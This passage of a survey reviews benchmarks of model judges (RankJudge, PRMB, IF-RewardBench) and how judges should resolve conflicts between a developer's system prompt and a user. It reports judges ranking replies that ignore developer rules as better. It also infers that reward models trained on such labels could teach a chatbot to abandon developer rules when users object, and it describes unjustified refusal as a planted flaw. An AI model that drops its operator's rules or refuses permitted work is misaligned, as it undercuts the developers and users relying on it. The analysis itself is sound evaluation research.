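Judges have more room to disagree on a broad question, such as how much more authentic one reply is than another, than on a specific one, such as whether a list contains lilies. *Conversation Coach* (2026), which describes a voice system for practicing difficult workplace conversations, used four model judges to rate how much two designs differed on about ten dimensions, including authenticity and how the system received feedback. The judges' Fleiss' kappa was 0.41. This number is imprecise because there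 were so few ratings, and the task differs in many ways from Hy-MultiTurn's.

### Naming the flaw as well as the winner

A judge can pick the better conversation for a bad reason. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tried to rule this out by planting a known flaw. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document, which was a machine learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's financial report. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant commits a single flaw in a single turn. There are seven possible flaws:

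- contradicting an earlier statement
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled reply
- making up an answer that the document doesn't contain
- forgetting an instruction from an earlier turn
- guessing at the meaning of an ambiguous question instead of asking
- refusing to answer for no good reason

A judge is marked correct only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. With five turns, a random guess would be right one time in 70.

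GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so they differ in more than the flaw. If the flaw is a made-up answer, the user in the better conversation also asks something the document can't answer, but the assistant says so. A judge therefore can't identify the worse conversation just by looking for an unanswerable question.

Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each judge and each pair of conversations as opponents. The judge wins if it earns credit on the pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867, and the small model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. Claude Opus 4.7 was eleventh with 1510, behind the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the freely downloadable Gemma 4 31B, so a good chatbot is evidently not always a good judge. Opus 4.7 would earn credit on a pair rated 1510 half the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro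 about 93% of the time.

The judges' ranking barely changed when they no longer had to identify the type of flaw to get credit. Weaker judges often labeled flaws "evasion" regardless of their actual type, and the lowest-ranked judge overused that label by about 42 percentage points.

The hardest flaw to identify was failing to ask a clarifying question. This fits the earlier finding that such questions are easy to undervalue, but some of the difficulty came from bad labels. The researchers checked 120 of the 703 pairs by hand and removed 17 as ambiguous or wrong, 11 of which involved this flaw. It isn't always clear whether a question is ambiguous enough that the assistant should ask what the user means.

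If the remaining 583 pairs had the same error rate, about 80 of them would also be faulty. Tang and colleagues removed the 34 pairs that judges found hardest, expecting most of the errors to be there. Even if all 34 were faulty, around 50 faulty pairs would remain among the final 652. These errors probably affect the exact ratings more than the ranking, since adding the hardest pairs back hardly changed the order.

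#### A change of author

GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge, but it had also written and checked the conversations. To see whether its role in making the conversations had affected its ranking, Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, of which 107 pairs were usable.

| Judge | Rank when GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs | Rank when Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 |
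| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 |

The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Each author clearly had an advantage on its own material.

Tang and colleagues describe this as self-preference. The same model wrote both conversations in every pair, so a preference for its own writing can't alone explain the result. Perhaps a model plants flaws in ways that it can also easily detect, or its criteria for "evasion" match the labels because it produced them. Hy-MultiTurn used judges from some of the same model families as the chatbots they graded and found no significant favoritism. Its scoring items had fixed answers, so a judge's own criteria for flaws could affect the scores less.

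A model's score on test material it wrote itself is a poor predictor of how well it judges other material.

Stronger models have been released since these tests, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. But the underlying difficulty remains, as the mistakes of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on PairPref showed.

### Counseling over six sessions

Some conversations continue for weeks, as in cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured form of counseling in which each session builds on the ones before. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 118 cases of this therapy, each with six sessions. The cases came from textbooks, professional demonstrations and an existing collection of simulated therapy.

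The judges saw a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far, and the most recent turns, rather than all six sessions in full. The preferred reply was what the counselor in the case had said. The rejected replies came from language models that the researchers had told to include a subtle fault, based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or not listened to.

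Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs. Individually, they chose the counselor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs, and the majority chose it in 96%. People agree with these labels much more than with most, so a judge that disagrees with the labels is usually wrong.

The researchers tested judges on pairs and on sets of five, in which the counselor's reply competed with four faulty ones.

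| Judge | Correct out of two replies | Correct out of five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B RM-RB2 (reward model) | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (reward model) | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 65.1% | 40.0% |
| Random choice | 50% | 20% |

Picking the best of five replies is harder for any judge than picking the better of two, so lower scores in the last column are to be expected. Zhou and colleagues conclude from them that tests with pairs can overestimate a judge. But if the top reward model had an independent 86.5% chance of ranking the counselor's reply above each of the four others, it would rank that reply first only 56% of the time, and it did so 67% of the time. The comparison is more useful for showing that the order of the judges depends on the task. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did worse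 than GPT-4o mini on pairs and much better on sets of five, so a developer who plans to pick the best of several drafts should test judges on that task.

Longer histories did not clearly make judges worse. The top reward model improved from an average of 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in later ones. GPT-4o mini got 62.3% of the sets of five right in the first session and between 58.9% and 68.5% in the last three. Zhou and colleagues report that most judges did worse on these sets in the middle and later sessions, and attribute this to more complex therapy. The sessions differ in material as well as in the amount of history. The judges also read summaries, so judging session six doesn't require reading six times as much text as judging session one.

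Judges may also have found many of the faults without using the history, since a reply that belittles the client is bad in any session. The main experiments always included the summaries, so they don't show how many pairs a judge could get right from the last few messages alone. If judges could find faults this way, that might help explain why a small reward model came first here, while a larger model from the same family averaged only 0.124 in IF-RewardBench, where the better reply depended on particular instructions.

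### Better instructions, more reasoning and repeated votes

To improve Opus 4.7's accuracy as a judge, Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the judge prompt, which added hints about the types of flaw, an explicit comparison of the possible answers, decision rules, or step-by-step reasoning. None made Opus 4.7 as accurate as either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 was with the original prompt.

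The researchers conclude that prompts can't make up for a lack of ability, and that developers should switch judges instead. The advice is sensible, but one model and four prompts are weak evidence for the claim about prompts. Their explanation is that Opus 4.7 controls how long it thinks and often stops too early. It wrote an average of 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That sounds more like too little thinking than too little ability, especially as Opus 4.7 ranked third on the conversations it had written.

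Effort alone doesn't explain the ranking either, since several judges in the middle of the table wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per pair.

Zhou and colleagues tried four common techniques on three older, smaller judges. The table shows how often each judge picked the counselor's reply out of five.

| Technique | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 62.7% | 55.8% | 40.0% |
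| Two worked examples | 60.0% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
| Reviewing and revising its own answer | 62.9% | 54.8% | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 57.8% | 50.5% | 25.4% |
| Added reference material on therapy | 65.8% | 60.3% | 48.1% |

Only the reference material helped all three judges. Worked examples made each judge slightly less accurate, although they had made GPT-4 more consistent in Zheng and colleagues' study. Asking for step-by-step reasoning hurt all three, and asking the smallest model to revise its answers left it close to random choice.

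Reasoning helped in IF-RewardBench. When Wen and colleagues switched it off in two models trained to reason before answering, scores with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.285 to 0.253 for Qwen-3-32B. Reasoning probably helped these models because they were trained to do it at length, whereas a small model told to think aloud can reason its way to a wrong answer. The tasks also differed, and careful steps may help more with checking a list of requirements than with choosing the kindest reply.

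Adding checklists and reference material helped the judge most. Both gave it information it would otherwise have had to supply itself. Techniques that only instructed the judge to reason differently had mixed results.

Repeated voting is another option. Wen and colleagues had the same two models judge each case up to nine times and took the majority verdict.

| Judge and task | One verdict | Three | Five | Seven | Nine |
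|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, unaided | 0.270 | 0.297 | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| GLM-4.6, checklist | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Qwen-3-32B, unaided | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| Qwen-3-32B, checklist | 0.285 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.298 | 0.294 |

Voting helped a little, and most of the benefit came from the first five votes. GLM-4.6 scored far higher with a checklist and a single verdict (0.422) than with seven verdicts and no checklist (0.304).

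Voting stops helping because it removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of noticing that the cooking app's user is vegetarian each time it reads the conversation, and gets the label right only when it notices. A majority of seven independent attempts would be right about 87% of the time. If the remark is easy to miss and the judge notices it only 30% of the time, the majority would be right about 13% of the time, so the developer would pay for seven verdicts and get a less reliable label than a single verdict would give.

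## Which reply should win when the system prompt and the user conflict?

Suppose the cooking assistant still has the system prompt "Answer in one sentence", and the user writes, "Give me the full recipe, step by step." One candidate reply packs a recipe into one long sentence, and the other lays out eight clear steps. The user would be happier with the eight steps, but they break the developer's only rule.

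To label this example, the rater needs an *instruction hierarchy*, a rule about whose instructions take priority when the system prompt and the user conflict. More context won't help, because the rater can already read both instructions. The one-sentence reply wins if the developer ranks higher, even if it irritates the user, and the eight-step reply wins if the latest request ranks higher.

### A blog post with two sets of rules

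IF-RewardBench, a benchmark by Wen and colleagues, tests how well judges rank replies by the requirements each one meets. Wen and colleagues published a case in which the system prompt and the user's instructions contradict each other on every point of format. The user wants a blog post about improving writing skills.

| | System prompt | User |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | exactly 3, marked with asterisks | exactly 5, marked with dashes |
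| Sections | exactly 4, separated by three asterisks | exactly 2, separated by three dashes |
| Words in capitals | at least 2 | none |

One reply has three bullets, four sections and the words "PROACTIVE" and "FOCUS" in capitals. The other has five bullets and two sections, all in lower case. Both give reasonable advice about writing, but the benchmark's checklist contains only the system prompt's requirements. The first reply meets all of them and the second meets none, so the benchmark labels the first as better.

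The paper prints the verdicts of three judges, all of which chose the reply with five bullets. Gemini-3-Flash listed the contradictions, then favored the user's request because it was the latest and most relevant to the task. GPT-5-mini counted the other reply's asterisks and capital letters as violations, although the developer had asked for them. GLM-4.6 reasoned in much the same way, finding that the five-bullet reply broke none of the key requirements.

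In a second case, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place to go on vacation, and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 again chose the reply that followed the user's instructions. GLM-4.6's stated reason was that good instruction following usually means putting the user's latest, more specific request first. Gemini-3-Flash chose the reply that followed the system prompt, on the grounds that system prompts usually rank highest, although it had applied the opposite principle to the blog post.

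### Worse than guessing

Wen and colleagues took 50 instructions from IHEval, a 2025 test of whether chatbots respect the instruction hierarchy. Sixteen judges ranked the replies without a checklist. The table compares some of their scores (Kendall's tau-b) with the same judges' scores on ordinary single-turn items. The last column converts the IHEval score into a share of pairs, assuming no ties.

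| Judge | Single-turn items | IHEval items | IHEval pairs ranked as labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.521 | 0.211 | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.589 | 0.161 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.098 | −0.397 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 | −0.474 | 26% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | 0.153 | −0.489 | 26% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.359 | −0.568 | 22% |

Random rankings would average a tau-b of 0. A negative score means a judge reversed more pairs than it ranked correctly. GLM-4.6 scored about −0.56, which is equivalent to putting about 22 of every 100 pairs in the labeled order and 78 in the opposite order, since (22 − 78)/100 = −0.56. Fourteen of the 16 judges scored below zero.

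GLM-4.6 told the replies apart very well but consistently ranked them the wrong way round. A confused judge would score near zero, not this far below it. Reversing GLM-4.6's rankings would give a score of 0.568, well above its score on single-turn items. Llama 3.3 and the Skywork reward model barely beat chance on single-turn items but were far below it here, probably because replies that follow contradictory format rules look so different.

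With only 50 items, the margin of error could be as large as 0.28 in either direction. The small positive scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash may be due to chance, but scores of −0.4 and below almost certainly aren't. Performance on real conflicts may have been even worse than the table shows, because some items may not contain a conflict. Kim and colleagues describe this part of IHEval as including both conflicting and compatible instructions, and Wen and colleagues describe the conflicts in their sample as frequent.

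### Were the judges wrong?

By the benchmark's labels, the judges were wrong to choose the five-bullet post. But their instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, ask for the reply that "follows the user's instructions better". The judges also receive the system prompt, without any explanation that it outranks the user, which is the rule behind the labels. A person who took these directions literally would choose the five-bullet post too.

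In a different task, judges worked through a checklist, and their instructions described the system prompt as rules that the chatbot must satisfy throughout the dialogue. Judges comparing two replies didn't get that description. They needed it more than the other judges, whose checklist had already settled any conflict between the system prompt and the user.

The wording of the judge instructions can't explain everything, though. Skywork's reward model takes no such instructions, yet it favored the wrong replies about three times out of four. It must have learned this tendency in training, perhaps from labels made by raters who never saw a system prompt.

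Researchers could test how much the wording matters by adding one sentence about priority to the judge instructions and rerunning the comparison. Wen and colleagues report no such run. A second check would swap the demands, so that the system prompt asks for five bullets and the user asks for three. A judge that consistently prioritizes either the system prompt or the user would reverse its verdict, but one that simply favors bullet points would not. The second check is useful because GPT-5-mini's explanation also cited the longer Algiers reply's more substantial reasons as a strength, so its verdict there wasn't based only on priority.

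Human raters might make the same choices as the judges. The IHEval labels can't show whether they would, because scripts assigned them by checking each reply against the system prompt's demands. The annotators who reviewed the ranked pairs had the checklist, so someone had already decided which instruction took priority. A fairer test of human opinion would show people both instructions and both replies without a checklist. Half of the raters could also see the priority rule, which would separate people who disagree with it from those who don't know it.

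### Should the latest request win?

GLM-4.6's argument for the user is reasonable. Lawyers follow similar principles when laws conflict, with a later law generally overriding an earlier one and a specific law overriding a general one. A developer writes a system prompt once, before thousands of conversations, and can't foresee what every user will need. Someone who uses a screen reader might ask for no bullet points because the software reads out every asterisk. Most developers would gladly agree if they knew. If the developer had no particular reason for wanting three bullets, insisting on them doesn't help anyone.

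But lawyers also hold that a national law overrides a town's bylaw, however recent or specific the bylaw. The case for putting the developer first is similar, because the developer is responsible for the whole application and may have reasons that neither the user nor the rater can see. OpenAI (2025) notes in its *Model Spec* that some developers feed a chatbot's replies into software that needs a precise format. For example, if a website splits a post wherever it finds three asterisks, a post that uses three dashes instead will break the page.

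Other rules are useless if users can cancel them. The developer of a homework app might instruct its chatbot to give hints instead of answers. The developer had in mind students who type "just tell me the answer." A rater who always sides with the latest request would label the full answer as better, and a chatbot trained on those labels would be unsuitable for homework.

Putting the developer first seems to be the better default for labeling. A rater usually can't tell a technical requirement from a whim, and wrongly enforcing a whim tends to do less harm than wrongly dropping a requirement. A developer who doesn't mind users changing a rule can add "unless the user asks for something else". The opposite default could also work if developers marked the rules that users may not change, but they would have to rewrite the system prompts already in use.

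The developer's priority has limits because a developer could use it against the user, for example by having the chatbot hide the cost of a subscription. OpenAI gives developers broad freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition may discourage an annoying format, but it offers little protection against a rule that users can't detect. Published policies therefore need some rules that even developers can't change.

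### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts instructions into levels, and a higher level overrides a lower one. OpenAI calls this hierarchy the "chain of command".

| Instruction | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks | Nobody |
| System rules and system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer messages | OpenAI, or the developer in a later message |
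| OpenAI's user-level defaults | Developers and users, if they do so explicitly |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Developers and users, even by implication |

OpenAI ranks user messages below developer messages and above its guidelines. A user can therefore override a guideline, even by implication. In OpenAI's example, asking the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. The chatbot's earlier replies, text that a user quotes and the output of other programs have no authority of their own.

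A later instruction replaces an earlier one only if both have the same level of authority. If a user asks for three bullets and then asks for five, the reply should have five. But if the developer asked for three, the user's later request doesn't replace that instruction. GLM-4.6 treated the two messages as if they came from the same person, so it let the later one replace the earlier one.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. The update also removed most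 of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. These defaults are OpenAI's own and don't include a developer's instructions, so this doesn't mean that users can now change the format of the blog post. When OpenAI retires a default about style, developers and users have more to decide, but the same one of them still has the final say.

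The new emphasis on intentions raises the harder question of whether a chatbot may drop a rule because it believes the developer wouldn't mind. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version about users, under which the model may raise considerations they have overlooked but shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. The passage applies the same approach to developers, so a good guess that the developer would accept five bullets isn't permission to write them.

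Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls the companies and individuals who build applications with Claude "operators". The January 2026 version compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions Claude should generally follow even without an explanation. Operators can change Claude's default behavior, and can give users more or less freedom to change it.

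Under the constitution, if a conflict seems to arise only because the operator didn't foresee a situation, Claude should work out what the operator would most plausibly want. In a genuine conflict, Claude should lean toward following the operator, unless that would mean actively working against the user, for example by deceiving them in a harmful way or keeping them from urgent help. More generally, Mowshowitz describes the *Model Spec* as rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

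For the blog post, both policies favor the three-bullet reply. This follows quite directly from the *Model Spec*, because a developer message outranks a user message and nothing in the system prompt lets the user change the format. The constitution leaves a little more to judgment. If three bullets seemed like a rough default that the operator never expected anyone to question, Claude might reasonably write five. But the system prompt uses the word "exactly" twice, which suggests the operator meant it.

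A better reply than either candidate would keep the developer's format and briefly mention that the format is fixed. Without that note, a user who asked for five bullets and got three would probably think the chatbot had miscounted. Under the constitution, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

Some conflicts disappear on a closer reading of the system prompt. Meta's meal-planning assistant had to plan every meal of the day, for three days unless the user gave a number. The developer therefore let users choose the number of days but not which meals to plan. If a user asks for "dinners for two days", a strict reading still requires every meal for those two days. A rater could argue that a developer who wants to help busy families would let one of them plan only dinners. Two careful raters could disagree about this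 even if both accept that the developer comes first.

### How wrong labels could train a chatbot to drop developer rules

If developers used judges like these to label training data, they could end up with a chatbot that abandons a system prompt as soon as a user objects. This is an inference from how reward models learn. Wen and colleagues tested the judges but didn't train a chatbot on their verdicts.

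Let *p* be the share of labels that favor the reply obeying the developer. If a Bradley–Terry reward model learned to match that share, the difference between its scores for the two replies would be

$$r(\text{obeys developer})-r(\text{obeys user})=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose careful human raters who know the priority rule get 95% of conflicts right, and a model judge gets 22% right, as GLM-4.6 did on the IHEval items. The table shows what happens as the judge supplies more of the labels.

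| Share of labels from the model judge | Labels that favor the developer | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2.94 |
| Half | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| Three quarters | 40% | −0.40 |
| All | 22% | −1.27 |

A positive difference rewards the chatbot for obeying the developer, and a negative one rewards it for obeying the user. The sign changes when the judge supplies about 62% of the labels. Even when the judge supplies only half, the careful raters' clear preference almost disappears. The exact threshold means little because the 50 IHEval items may not resemble the conflicts in a real dataset, but the effect still matters because large projects often get most of their labels from models.

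The damage could be hard to notice because most conversations contain no conflict, and in those the judge might correctly reward replies that follow the system prompt. The reward model could then learn to favor obeying the developer until the user asks for something else. A chatbot trained this way would do well on any test in which the user never objects. In the homework app, for example, it would follow the rule until a student asked for the answer. If the chatbot learned to give in to users from harmless disputes about bullet points, it might do the same with more important rules, though no experiment described here tested that.

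Training data that includes system prompts doesn't necessarily teach a model which instructions to follow when the system prompt and the user conflict. For example, the pairs Lee and colleagues built can teach a model to tell which system prompt a reply fits, but they weren't designed to teach it what to do when the user asks for the opposite. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work that addressed this more directly, either by training models on which source of instructions takes priority or by changing the models' design to keep the sources separate.

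Labeling every conflict in the developer's favor might teach a chatbot to refuse the person with the screen reader, or to insist on breakfast when a family wants only dinner. To avoid this, the training data would need both examples where the developer leaves a choice to the user and examples where the developer doesn't.

Developers can make these conflicts easier to label by stating in the system prompt which rules are firm. Raters would have little to argue about if the prompt included "Use exactly three bullet points, even if the user asks for a different number" or "Use three bullet points unless the user asks for a different number." The blog post's system prompt includes neither kind of instruction, so the label depends on a rule that nobody gave the judges.
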